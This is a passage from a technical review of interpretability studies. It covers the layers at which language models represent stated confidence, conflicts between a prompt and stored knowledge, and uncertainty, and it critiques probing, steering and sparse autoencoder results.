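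- In the noising experiment, they replace the state at one of these positions with an average over other questions. This partly disrupts the stated confidence, and the effect at the line break again peaks at layer 25.
- In the swap experiment, they insert the state from a different question. A state from a low-confidence case lowers the confidence of a high-confidence case, and the reverse swap raises it, with a peak at layer 26. Swaps between cases with the same confidence serve as a control for other differences between the questions.

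Near-complete recovery at the final colon is unsurprising in late layers, since the model turns that hidden state directly into its output. The earlier peak at the line break is more informative. Kumaran and colleagues expected only partial recovery there, because they restored one position at one layer while the damaged answer tokens still affected all the others. They think retrieval from the line break is the main route but not the only one, and say the result also fits a model with several overlapping mechanisms.

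With a shorter prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the final colon to the line break changes the stated digit in up to 21 per cent of cases. Blocking a control path changes it in about 10 per cent, and so does blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer. The model therefore doesn't seem to assess the answer from scratch at the colon, but the digit usually stays the same even without the direct path from the line break. With the original prompt, blocking that path has no effect, perhaps because the information can travel through the more than 100 tokens in between.

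Blocking the line break's access to the answer has its strongest effect at layers 22 to 28, while blocking the path to the colon has its strongest effect at layers 30 to 36. This order supports storage followed by retrieval. But each test blocks 12 consecutive layers, so the ranges are less precise than they look. In the steering and patching experiments, the researchers tested every layer from 20 to 35 but only a few outside that range.

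Kumaran and colleagues also used linear probes to predict the model's stated confidence. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities explain 10 per cent of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the line break explains a further 38 per cent. They conclude that the model's assessment of its answer's quality goes beyond token probabilities. But stated confidence predicts correctness slightly less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 against 0.75), so some of the extra variation may be bias or noise.

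At the line break, the probe's extra 38 per cent peaks around layer 40, some 15 layers after steering and patching have their largest effect. This resembles the ten-block toy model from the first section, in which a signal stays readable after the model has passed it on. Someone who chose a layer by the probe alone would therefore miss the layers where interventions work best.

The pattern also appears with a numeric confidence scale, with maths and exam questions, and in Qwen2.5-7B, although steering has a weaker effect in that model. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping again point to the line break, but replacing the state there with an average has no effect. Information about confidence builds up over the model's written reasoning, and a probe can read it at the last reasoning token about as well as at the line break. The reasoning therefore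 seems to supply other copies of this information, which the model can use when the copy at the line break is missing.

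## At which layers does a conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge appear?

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe begins to detect that a passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge about a quarter of the way through the layers, and it works best a little before the middle. In a Qwen model of similar size, the best layer is at about 70 per cent of the depth. Researchers can also change whether a model follows the passage or its stored knowledge by intervening in these regions. There is much weaker evidence that the model first detects the conflict and then selects which of the two to follow.

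### One question with two answers

Suppose that a model receives the question "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" on its own and answers "Leonardo da Vinci". The answer must come from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. A researcher can then put a passage in front of the same question:

| Prompt | Answer in the passage | Answer in memory | Likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | None | Leonardo | Leonardo |
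| Original passage and question | Leonardo | Leonardo | Leonardo |
| Edited passage and question | Claude Monet | Leonardo | Leonardo or Monet |

This design gives two labels. The conflict label separates the second row from the third, and the researcher knows it before running the model. The source label applies only to the third row and depends on which answer the model gives. A probe trained on the conflict label tests whether the hidden state differs when the prompt contradicts stored knowledge, while a probe trained on the source label predicts which of the two the model's answer will follow.

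Longpre and colleagues built NQ-Swap, a dataset of many such pairs, in 2021. They took questions that people had typed into a search engine and replaced the answer in the accompanying passage with another name of the same type.

### Probes for the conflict and for the chosen source

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes for both labels at every layer of Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B, which each have 32 layers. They used NQ-Swap and two similar datasets, Macnoise and ConflictQA. They first recorded each model's answer without a passage, then ran the model with a passage that supported this answer and with one that contradicted it. For each run with a passage, they saved the hidden state at the final-token position and the separate updates from attention and the MLP. No question appeared in both the training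 and the test data, and they trained every probe 20 times with different random seeds.

For Llama3-8B on NQ-Swap, the conflict probe's accuracy is at chance in the early layers. It rises from about layer 8 to a peak of about 90 per cent at layer 14, then declines slightly towards the end. Accuracy also peaks at layers 13 to 14 in Llama2-7B, on all three datasets. After layer 14, probes on the attention and MLP updates do much worse than probes on the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later blocks add no information about the conflict, in which case the residual stream would only carry forward what earlier blocks added.

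The peak comes a few layers before layers 17 and 18, which Cohen and colleagues found to be the best for correctness in similar models. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so the gap is approximate.

The source probe uses only conflict prompts. Its performance improves gradually from the first layer to layer 16 or 17. Since the conflict probe peaks earlier, at layers 13 to 14, Zhao and colleagues infer that the model selects a source after it detects the conflict.

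They also found that between layers 20 and 30 of Llama3-8B, a few large coordinates dominate the hidden state more when the model follows the passage than when it follows its memory. The researchers call this skewness, but their measures (kurtosis, the Hoyer index and the Gini index) capture this dominance. For example, (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) have the same length, but a single coordinate dominates the first. The average length hardly differs between the two groups of hidden states, so growth in length, which complicated the study of hedging words, can't explain this result. However, the two groups contain different questions and lead to different answers, so the pattern may reflect what the model is about to output rather than its choice of source.

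### A conflict or an odd passage?

Editing a passage can make it odd in ways unrelated to the question. If Monet replaces Leonardo throughout a passage about the Mona Lisa, the text describes Monet working in Florence around 1503. A probe that detects this mismatch could separate edited from original passages without detecting any contradiction between the passage and the model's own answer.

Zhao and colleagues don't report a control for this. Their results on ConflictQA help a little, because that dataset comes from work on coherent counter-evidence, where the whole passage supports the false answer. Two further kinds of prompt would better show whether a probe detects conflict or editing. A probe for conflict should respond to an unedited passage that corrects a false belief of the model, but not to an edited passage about a fact the model doesn't know.

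*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) tests whether such a probe carries over to a different task. Yen trained probes on 852 NQ-Swap hidden states from a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with compressed weights. The model has 28 layers. On held-out NQ-Swap examples, accuracy was 0.56 at layer 8, 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. The best accuracy was about the same as in Llama, but occurred at a normalised depth of 0.71 instead of 0.44.

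Yen also found that the way NQ-Swap is split into training and test data can distort a probe's accuracy. The dataset stores each question twice, once with the original passage and once with the edited one. If one version is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe is tested on a near-copy of a training example, but with the opposite label. At layer 8, this lowers the accuracy from 0.56 to 0.24, well below chance. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all versions of a question on the same side of the split.

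For the new task, Yen changed a year in biographies of famous people and asked the model to split each biography into individual claims and correct any errors. In 108 claims the model restored the original year, and in 62 it copied the altered one. The NQ-Swap probe separates these two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 20, 0.53 at layer 22 and 0.98 at layer 28.

The last value is less impressive when compared with random directions, which at layer 28 mostly score between 0.09 and 0.91. A random direction can score this well when the groups form compact, distant clusters. For example, if two groups of points are centred at (0, 0) and (3, 4), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, ranking the points by their first coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.98 without any training. Reversing that ranking gives 0.02, and ranking along the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.5. After correction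 for testing 21 layers, only the score at layer 28 beats the random directions, and only for two of the three ways Yen generated them.

This result shows that high scores on small datasets can mislead, but it doesn't settle what the NQ-Swap probe detects. Both groups of claims come from altered biographies, so a pure conflict detector should respond to both and fail to separate them. The comparison instead tests whether the probe detects which source the model chose. Yen also compared claims that contradict the biography with claims that faithfully repeat it. The probe scores 0.82 on that comparison at layer 20, which is still within the range of scores from random directions. Yen trained the probe at the end of a prompt but applied it at the end of a claim, so part of the failure may come from the change of position.

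### Steering the choice with sparse autoencoder features

If the middle layers contain information that the model uses to choose a source, changing that information should change the answer. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, followed up the probing study with a method called SpARE, which works as follows:

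1. They run the model on conflict prompts and divide the hidden states at the final-token position according to whether the model follows the passage or its memory.
2. A sparse autoencoder converts each hidden state into feature activations.
3. For each feature, they compute the mutual information between its activation and the chosen source, which measures how much one reveals about the other. They keep the top features, which together account for 7 per cent of the total in Llama3-8B and 1 per cent in Gemma2-9B.
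4. A feature counts as a context feature if it is more active on average when the model follows the passage, and as a memory feature otherwise.
5. To steer towards memory, they subtract the context features from the hidden state and add the memory features.

The size of the edit depends on the prompt. Let z be a feature's current activation, and let c and m be the typical activations of a context feature and a memory feature when their own side wins. The method removes and adds

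$$z^- = \min(z, c), \qquad z^+ = \max(m - z, 0)$$

and changes the hidden state to

$$h' = h + \alpha\left(-\sum_i z_i^- f_i + \sum_j z_j^+ f_j\right)$$

where the first sum runs over context features, the second over memory features, and each f is the feature's direction. If a context feature has an activation of 3 and a typical value of 5, the method removes 3. If a memory feature has an activation of 1 and a typical value of 4, it adds 3. The factor α, which is 2 for Llama3-8B, then doubles both changes.

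The main experiments edit layers 13 to 16 of Llama3-8B, layers 12 to 15 of Llama2-7B, and layers 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of Gemma2-9B, which has 42. The table gives the percentage of conflict questions on which the model outputs the desired answer, without and with steering:

| Model | NQ-Swap, memory | NQ-Swap, passage | Macnoise, memory | Macnoise, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 | 19.0 → 30.7 | 69.4 → 92.2 |
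| Llama2-7B | 22.2 → 43.8 | 41.7 → 69.3 | 22.4 → 35.4 | 62.4 → 87.3 |
| Gemma2-9B | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 | 17.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 88.0 |

These are large effects, especially towards the passage. But even with steering, the models give the remembered answer in fewer than half of cases, although they all answered from memory when there was no passage. Changing the examples in the prompt to demonstrate the desired behaviour also works well on NQ-Swap. It raises Llama3-8B to 43.7 per cent for memory and 73.4 per cent for the passage, about 4 points below SpARE.

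The method requires both removal and addition. With removal alone, the model gives neither answer, and with addition alone, it does worse than with no steering.

When Zhao and colleagues edited one layer at a time in Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B, edits worked best in the middle layers, where their conflict probes also score highest. In Kumaran and colleagues' study of stated confidence, by contrast, the probe peaked about 15 layers after the interventions. The overlap in Zhao and colleagues' results makes it more plausible that the model uses the information in these layers. It doesn't show that the model uses the signal the conflict probe found, because they selected the features to edit by the source label.

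### Attention heads with changing roles

Other researchers have looked for the components that retrieve each answer. According to later accounts of their work, Jin and colleagues proposed in 2024 that some attention heads promote only stored knowledge ("memory heads") and others only the context ("context heads"). Switching off one type would push the model towards the other source. In the same year, Ortu and colleagues described a competition between a mechanism that recalls a fact and one that copies a false statement from the prompt, and traced it through the layers.

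Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many components don't have such a fixed role. They asked a 26-layer Gemma model for the capitals of countries, with three kinds of prompt:

- a clean prompt with no false information
- a substitution conflict, in which one sentence names a false capital
- a coherent conflict, in which a whole paragraph argues for the false capital

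They then set the output of one component at a time to zero and measured the change in the probability of the true capital. Removing almost any component lowers this probability with clean prompts and raises it with coherent conflicts. The results are mixed with substitution conflicts. Removal raises the probability in all three cases for only one of the 26 MLPs, six of the 26 attention modules, and none of the complete layers.

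Part of this inconsistency comes from the starting probabilities. With coherent conflicts, the true capital's probability starts at about 0.03, so removing a component can lower it by at most 0.03 but could raise it by up to 0.97. With clean prompts, the model is nearly always right, so there is little room for improvement. General damage to the model could therefore have opposite effects in the two cases even if every component played the same role in both.

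The results for individual heads are more specific. The table shows what happens to the probabilities of the two answers when Li and colleagues remove each of four influential heads:

| Conflict and answer | Layer 8, head 0 | Layer 15, head 6 | Layer 9, head 3 | Layer 13, head 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, false capital | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Substitution, true capital | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
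| Coherent, false capital | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Coherent, true capital | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

Removing either of the last two heads makes the true capital more likely in a coherent conflict and the false capital more likely in the other kind. General damage would also lower the false capital's probability in a coherent conflict, but it wouldn't be expected to move so much of that probability to the true capital. All four heads are in layers 8 to 15, roughly the same middle region as the SpARE edits in Llama, but a head's location doesn't predict whether it will favor the prompt or stored knowledge.

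Removing many heads at once can also be less effective than removing a few. In coherent conflicts, removing the best head raises the probability of the true capital from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raises it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raises it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to later heads, which may behave differently because removing earlier heads changes their input.

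Their own method, JuICE, works around the problem by running the model twice. It saves the outputs of a few heads during a normal first run, then adds scaled copies of those outputs in the second. The researchers used only four examples to choose heads that help in every kind of conflict. JuICE raises Gemma's average accuracy across six sets of facts from 11.3 to 75.3 per cent in substitution conflicts and from 0.2 to 73.4 per cent in coherent ones. A few heads are therefore consistent enough to control the answer, although many others are not.

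### Does detection come before the choice?

The two probe peaks don't establish that layer 14 detects the conflict and layer 16 or 17 settles it, because a probe can peak well after the block that wrote the signal, as in the ten-block toy model. The starts of the two curves don't suggest that order either. The source probe improves from the first layer onwards, while the conflict probe's accuracy stays at chance until about layer 8 (although its AUROC rises earlier). This early information about the source may just reflect the question, since a model is probably more likely to stick to its memory on well-known facts.

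SpARE provides evidence that the two probes measure overlapping things. Zhao and colleagues steered Llama3-8B at layer 15 and then applied their conflict probes to the changed hidden states. Steering towards memory immediately made the conflict harder to detect, and steering towards the passage made it easier, even though the passage contradicted the model's memory just as much as before. The conflict probes therefore seem to respond partly to how strongly the model favours the passage's answer.

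A model can also settle a conflict without detecting it. Li and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer in which a single attention head in the second layer retrieves both answers at once. It attends to the context answer with a strength of exp(C₁) and to the subject of the stored fact with a strength of exp(C₂), and it writes the two answers to the output with weights C₃ and C₄. The model outputs the remembered answer if

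$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

With C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1.5 and C₄ = 2, the two sides are 7.4 and 9.0, so the model outputs the stored answer. No component checks whether the two answers agree. A probe could still detect the conflict after this layer, because the hidden state contains two different answers instead of one. In such a model, the conflict would become detectable in the same step that resolves it.

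The final-token position may also be the wrong place to look for the start of the process. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studies models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contains a false statement about a person, building or artwork, followed by the subject's name or picture and a question about it. The models answer from memory much more often when given a picture than when given a name. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma-3-12B gives the remembered answer in 2 per cent of cases with a name and 83 per cent with a picture. The gap varies a lot between models and questions, and is almost absent in Gemma-3-27B.

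Earlier research found that MLPs in the early and middle layers retrieve facts about a person or thing at the tokens that name it. Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention from these tokens to the false statement, first in the first layer and then over more and more layers. For names, this pushed the models strongly towards the remembered answer. When the researchers also restored the MLP outputs from the normal run, most of the shift disappeared, so attention to the false statement normally prevents the MLPs from retrieving the stored fact. For pictures, blocking attention had little effect. The researchers argue that the model recognises what is in the picture too late for this suppression to work.

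So for names, part of the conflict between the prompt and stored knowledge plays out at tokens before the question's last one. Even at its best layer, a probe on the last token may be detecting the result of suppression that happened at those earlier tokens.

### Swapping the authority of a claim

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested more directly which layers affect the choice. They kept the false claim fixed and varied how the prompt presents it, so the oddness of the claim can't explain any difference between the prompts. A high-authority prompt states that "The grass is definitely purple", while a low-authority prompt mentions an unverified rumour that the grass is purple.

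The authority direction at each layer is the average hidden state of high-authority prompts minus that of low-authority prompts. These prompts contained only true claims, so that the direction wouldn't depend on a conflict. Adding the direction at layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B raises the rate at which the model follows a low-authority false claim from 14 to 76 per cent. Subtracting it lowers the rate for high-authority claims from 90 to 6 per cent.

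Steering can push a hidden state far beyond its usual range, so the researchers also exchanged natural values between matched prompts. If s is the authority direction with length 1, a low-authority hidden state receives the high-authority value along s and keeps everything else:

$$h'_L = h_L + \big(s \cdot h_H - s \cdot h_L\big)\, s$$

They did this both ways, at eight layers in the same run (every second layer from 10 to 24 in Qwen and Llama). They report that the exchange closes 68 per cent of the gap between high and low authority in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent in OLMo-2-7B, while random directions have almost no effect.

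These percentages add the effects of both exchanges, so a complete exchange would score 200 per cent rather than 100. Suppose the model follows 90 per cent of high-authority claims and 10 per cent of low-authority ones, a gap of 80 points. If the exchanges lower the first rate to 63 per cent and raise the second to 37 per cent, the two changes add up to 54 points, or 68 per cent of the gap, although each rate has moved by only a third of it. The authority direction therefore accounts for a real but minor part of the effect.

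In Qwen, the effects of these edits rise after layer 16 and peak around layers 18 to 20, almost exactly where Yen's conflict probe works best in the same model. This comparison doesn't show the separation between detection and choice that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama, but the two Qwen studies used different tasks.

Shih and colleagues also show that a readable signal can have little effect on a model's choices. In questions about states and countries, a direction computed on one topic separates high from low authority on the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995 at every layer. Yet exchanging values along this direction at a single layer shifts the model's choices by at most 4 percentage points, while authority itself shifts them by 45 to 49. Exchanging values at several layers might have a larger effect, but they didn't test this for these topics. They did test it for colours and materials,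 where directions from the colour questions closed 9 per cent of the gap on the material questions, compared with 57 per cent for directions from the material questions themselves.

### Conflicts within the prompt and within memory

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews a common division of knowledge conflicts into three types: conflicts between the context and the model's stored knowledge, conflicts between parts of the context, and conflicts within the stored knowledge.

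*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied conflicts within the context by giving models examples of a rule, some of them corrupted to follow a different rule. Probes detected both rules in the hidden states, most prominently in the early to middle layers. The models thus seem to represent both rules for a while instead of discarding one immediately.

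*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) compares conflict types in two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters each. Probes detect contradictions between text and stored knowledge, and between text and an image, with an AUROC above 0.93. Detection of both types peaks at layers 15 to 22 and then declines, so a contradiction between two parts of the prompt is easiest to detect at about the same depth as one between the prompt and memory. The probes classify tokens in the models' written reasoning, so they may partly detect that a model has already mentioned the contradiction.

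Conflicts within stored knowledge appear later, though they were measured differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) compared a GPT2-XL model that had learned contradictory facts with one that had learned consistent facts. Under the logit lens, the entropy of the next-token prediction falls at the same rate in both models until they diverge at layer 40 of 48. The study suggests that the contradictory knowledge has an effect only in the final layers. However, the logit lens can miss information that isn't yet in output coordinates, so a probe might find the conflict much earlier.

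The table gives layer numbers as published, for the studies that report them. Several of these studies count layers from 0, and counting from 1 instead would raise their normalised depths by 0.02 to 0.04.

| Study | Model | What it measures | Layers | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (probing) | Llama3-8B | Conflict probe | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
| Zhao and colleagues (probing) | Llama3-8B | Source probe | 16–17 of 32 | 0.50–0.53 |
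| Zhao and colleagues (SpARE) | Llama3-8B | Layers steered | 13–16 of 32 | 0.41–0.50 |
| Zhao and colleagues (SpARE) | Gemma2-9B | Layers steered | 23–25 and 29–31 of 42 | 0.55–0.74 |
| Yen | Qwen2.5-7B | Conflict probe | 20 of 28 | 0.71 |
| Shih and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Effect of authority edits | 18–20 of 28 | 0.64–0.71 |
| *Where Knowledge Collides* | GPT2-XL | Entropy under the logit lens | 40 of 48 | 0.83 |

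The two Llama3-8B probes lie within 0.1 of each other in relative depth, and so do the two results for Qwen2.5-7B. But the conflict probes for Llama and Qwen are 0.27 apart, even though both studies used NQ-Swap and the final-token position. For this signal, the best layer seems to depend more on the model than on whether the label is conflict or source. The claim that models detect a conflict before choosing a source rests on a gap of two to four layers in Llama models. Confirming it would require tests in other model families and an intervention that removes the conflict signal before the choice.

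## What do sparse autoencoders show about uncertainty at each depth?

In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the sparse autoencoder features that track output entropy most closely are in the last third of the layers. In Llama, three features just past the middle best predict whether the answer will be right. Features that respond to either familiar or unfamiliar names distinguish the two even earlier, about a third of the way through Gemma 2 2B.

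SpARE, described in the previous section, uses sparse autoencoder features to steer a model toward using either a passage or its memory. The studies below look for features related to uncertainty and error.

### Four groups of questions

Models are often wrong when they are uncertain, so a feature that is more active on wrong answers may only be tracking uncertainty. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to separate uncertainty from incorrectness. They used one published SAE per layer for each of two models. They searched for features using half of the 14,042 four-option exam questions in the MMLU test set and checked the results on the other half.

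For each question, they recorded whether the model's top option was right and computed the entropy of its probabilities over the four options. They labeled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Group A | Group B |
| Uncertain | Group C | Group D |

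They then compared each feature's activations in group C with those in group A, where all the answers are right and only confidence differs. A second comparison, of B with A, holds confidence roughly constant and varies correctness. Both use the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the activations of two groups together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. A feature passes a comparison if p is below 0.05 and its mean activation is higher in the uncertain or wrong group. This gives three kinds of feature:

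| Kind of feature | Passes C against A | Passes B against A | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Yes | No | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | No | Yes | 255 | 3,778 |
| Mixed | Yes | Yes | 102 | 934 |

The paper calls the mixed features "confounded". Gemma has 11 times as many uncertainty features as Llama, even though its dictionaries are half as large. Patel and colleagues think this is probably because the SAEs were built and trained differently, so the counts are a poor guide to how much uncertainty each model represents.

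"Pure" means only that a feature failed the other test, possibly because the groups were too small. Confident answers are mostly right, so group B (confident and wrong) is probably much smaller than group A (confident and right). If Llama gets 90 per cent of its most confident quarter right, B contains about 175 questions and A about 1,580. A feature that tracks both uncertainty and errors could then pass the first comparison and narrowly fail the second. Neither comparison uses group D, the uncertain wrong answers, although these are presumably the most common kind of error.

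### Effect sizes rise with depth

To measure how strongly a feature separates two groups, Patel and colleagues used Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{s_p}$$

Unlike the raw distances in the study of hedging words, d doesn't grow merely because hidden states get longer, since it is divided by the spread at the same layer. In both models, the effect sizes of all three kinds of feature are negligible in the first third of the layers, moderate in the middle third and largest in the last third. The highest d is above 6 for pure uncertainty features but below 0.8 for incorrectness and mixed features. If activations followed normal curves with equal spread, a d of 0.8 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.71, and a d of 6 would mean almost perfect separation.

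The method exaggerates this difference. Leaving out the middle half of the questions makes uncertain and confident answers easier to tell apart. Suppose that entropy and a feature's activation follow a joint normal distribution. The table shows the d that results from comparing the top and bottom quarters of entropy, and from comparing the top and bottom halves:

| Correlation between activation and entropy | d between quarters | d between halves |
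|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| 1.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 |

Real entropies and SAE activations aren't normally distributed, so d can exceed 5.2. But a d above 6 suggests the feature is close to a copy of the output entropy. Leaving out the middle half of the data raises d for entropy but not for correctness, which has no middle half to leave out.

Another reason mixed features have low values is that Patel and colleagues give each one the smaller of its two effect sizes. A feature with a d of 5 for uncertainty and 0.5 for incorrectness therefore counts as 0.5.

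Near-copies of the entropy are to be expected in late layers. The model computes its four option probabilities from the last hidden state, so the entropy is an exact function of that state, as is any label computed from the output. Earlier layers contain the information needed to reproduce such a label only to the extent that the prediction has already formed. Correctness also depends on the answer key, which the model is never given, so no layer has to contain it. The late rise for pure uncertainty features may therefore show only where the output forms, not where the model first represents that it lacks an answer.

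### Three features that predict correctness

Patel and colleagues also trained a logistic regression at each layer of Llama to predict whether the answer was right, using only the activations of one kind of feature. Mixed features reach an AUROC of 0.749 at layer 16 of 32. They do best at layer 18, where three of them reach 0.787. The output entropy, which requires running all 32 layers, reaches 0.805. Cohen and colleagues' probes also predicted correctness best at layer 18 in the same model.

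The classifier does best at different layers from those with the largest effect sizes, partly because Cohen's d assesses one feature at a time, while a classifier can combine several weak ones. If three independent features each separate right from wrong answers with a d of 0.65, one of them alone gives an AUROC of 0.68, but the best combination has a d of √3 × 0.65, or 1.13, and an AUROC of 0.79. A classifier can therefore predict correctness well from a layer where no single feature has a large effect.

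Some layers may do better on the layer curve simply because they supply more features to the classifier. Llama has 102 mixed features over 32 layers, an average of about three per layer, but the number varies between layers.

The three features may also predict correctness largely because they track uncertainty. The classifier covers all the questions, including those on which the model is uncertain, and entropy alone predicts correctness well. An early estimate of the final entropy could therefore score close to 0.8 without any separate information about errors. One could check this by adding the three features to the entropy and seeing whether the AUROC rises above 0.805, or by testing the features on questions with similar entropy. Patel and colleagues report neither test.

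Sparse autoencoder features can help decide which questions to leave unanswered. If Llama answers only when the classifier gives it at least a 60 per cent chance of being right, it answers 53 per cent of the questions and gets 81.3 per cent of those right, compared with 61.9 per cent when it answers everything. When the researchers gave the model a fifth option, "I don't know", it answered 91 per cent of the questions and got 63.7 per cent of those right. At nearly the same coverage (90 per cent), using the classifier gives 66.0 per cent accuracy. But the paper doesn't report results for an entropy threshold, which might do at least as well, since entropy has the higher AUROC.

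### Suppression

To test whether the model uses these features, Patel and colleagues set their activations to zero at the final-token position. They decode the SAE activations before and after this change and add the difference to the original hidden state. The part that the SAE fails to reconstruct cancels out, which leaves

$$h' = h - \sum_{i \in S} z_i f_i$$

where S is the set of suppressed features, z_i is a feature's activation and f_i its direction. As a control, the researchers ran the procedure without suppressing any features and found no change in the output. This result was guaranteed, because with an empty sum h′ equals h.

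Patel and colleagues first suppressed up to five features of each kind per layer, one at a time, choosing those with the largest effect sizes. Suppressing pure uncertainty features in late layers reduced accuracy the most. Suppressing one at layer 31 of Llama lowered accuracy by 10.21 percentage points, and the largest drop in Gemma, also from a late-layer feature, was 8.70 points. They call these features functionally essential.

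These losses are far too large to be noise, but they don't show that the model uses an estimate of its own uncertainty. After an edit at layer 31, the model has little or no computation left to compensate. The edit can also affect the scores of the option letters almost directly. Suppose a feature raises the score of option C, and the model tends to be less confident when it picks C. The feature would pass the uncertainty test, and suppressing it would make the model miss many questions whose correct answer is C.

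Patel and colleagues found that pure incorrectness features had almost no effect on accuracy. In Llama, 68 per cent of the 137 features they tested left accuracy nearly unchanged, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42 per cent of 195 features had no effect, and the average change was −0.01 points. These features also predicted correctness barely better than chance.

For the mixed features, the researchers added a screening step. They kept only those features whose suppression on the first half of the questions lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. This left 55 in Llama and 39 in Gemma, which they suppressed together on the second half. The random features in the table passed the same screen, with the same number in each layer:

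| Suppressed features | Llama, accuracy | Llama, entropy | Gemma, accuracy | Gemma, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.91% | 0.824 | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Random | 61.96% | 0.818 | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Llama's gain of 1.10 points is 77 extra right answers out of about 7,021. The paper gives no error bars, but the standard error of the net change is about √F if F answers switch between right and wrong. Llama's gain is therefore statistically significant unless more than about 1,540 answers switch, or 22 per cent of the total. Gemma's gain is only 14 answers, which wouldn't be significant if more than about 50 switched. The same features also raise accuracy on two other sets of questions, by 0.70 to 0.81 points in Llama and 0.23 to 0.63 in Gemma.

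The drop in entropy is much larger than the gain in accuracy. If the entropies use natural logarithms and the other three options share the remaining probability equally, an entropy of 0.824 means the top option has a probability of 76 per cent, and an entropy of 0.205 means it has 96 per cent. Yet the model is right only 63 per cent of the time, so suppression seems to make Llama considerably overconfident. The mixed features may usefully keep the model's confidence down when it is likely to be wrong, although Patel and colleagues describe them as detrimental to output quality.

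That description also depends on the screening. Of Llama's 102 mixed features, 59 pass a screen for accuracy alone, so suppressing any one of the other 43 makes the model less accurate. A screen for lower entropy alone keeps 86 features, and suppressing these together lowers accuracy by 10.78 points. Of the 160 pure uncertainty features tested in Llama, 63 pass the full screen, and suppressing those together lowers entropy by 0.38 while barely changing accuracy. Both kinds therefore include some features that are necessary for accuracy and some that aren't. The contrast between "essential" and "detrimental" comes partly from describing one kind before screening and the other after it.

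The effect of suppressing the 55 features also can't be attributed to a particular depth, because the features are spread over many layers and Patel and colleagues suppressed them all in the same run.

### How stable are the three kinds?

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. If no feature had a real effect, a two-sided test at 0.05 would still give a significant positive difference for 2.5 per cent of them, or 250 out of every 10,000. Llama has only 255 pure incorrectness features, so depending on how many features they tested, a substantial share of these could be chance findings. That would also explain why suppressing them does nothing and why they hardly predict errors.

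The kinds also depend on where one draws the line between confident and uncertain. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, they got these results:

| Kind of feature | Stay in the same kind, Llama | Stay in the same kind, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 38.7% | 61.1% |
| Pure incorrectness | 7.5% | 16.4% |
| Mixed | 90.2% | 63.1% |

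When the test includes all the questions, most of the incorrectness features that change category become mixed, and only about 19 of Llama's 255 remain purely about incorrectness. This change counts against the idea that they were all chance findings. Patel and colleagues argue that the strict split isolates the cleanest incorrectness features and that their lack of effect is therefore real. A simpler explanation is that the strict split leaves too few questions to detect these features' link with uncertainty. The paper's claim that models encode uncertainty and incorrectness in distinct features depends on a category that mostly disappears under a different threshold.

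The evidence is firmer for the features that track entropy, since their effects are large and appear in both models. But all of it comes from multiple-choice questions, and Patel and colleagues note that features with no effect on those questions may matter when a model writes longer answers.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model can also have features that respond to whether it can recall facts about the subject of a question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, counted it as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and left out the rest.

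The researchers read the hidden state at the last token of the name. For each SAE feature, they computed how often it is active on unknown names and subtracted how often it is active on known ones:

$$s = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

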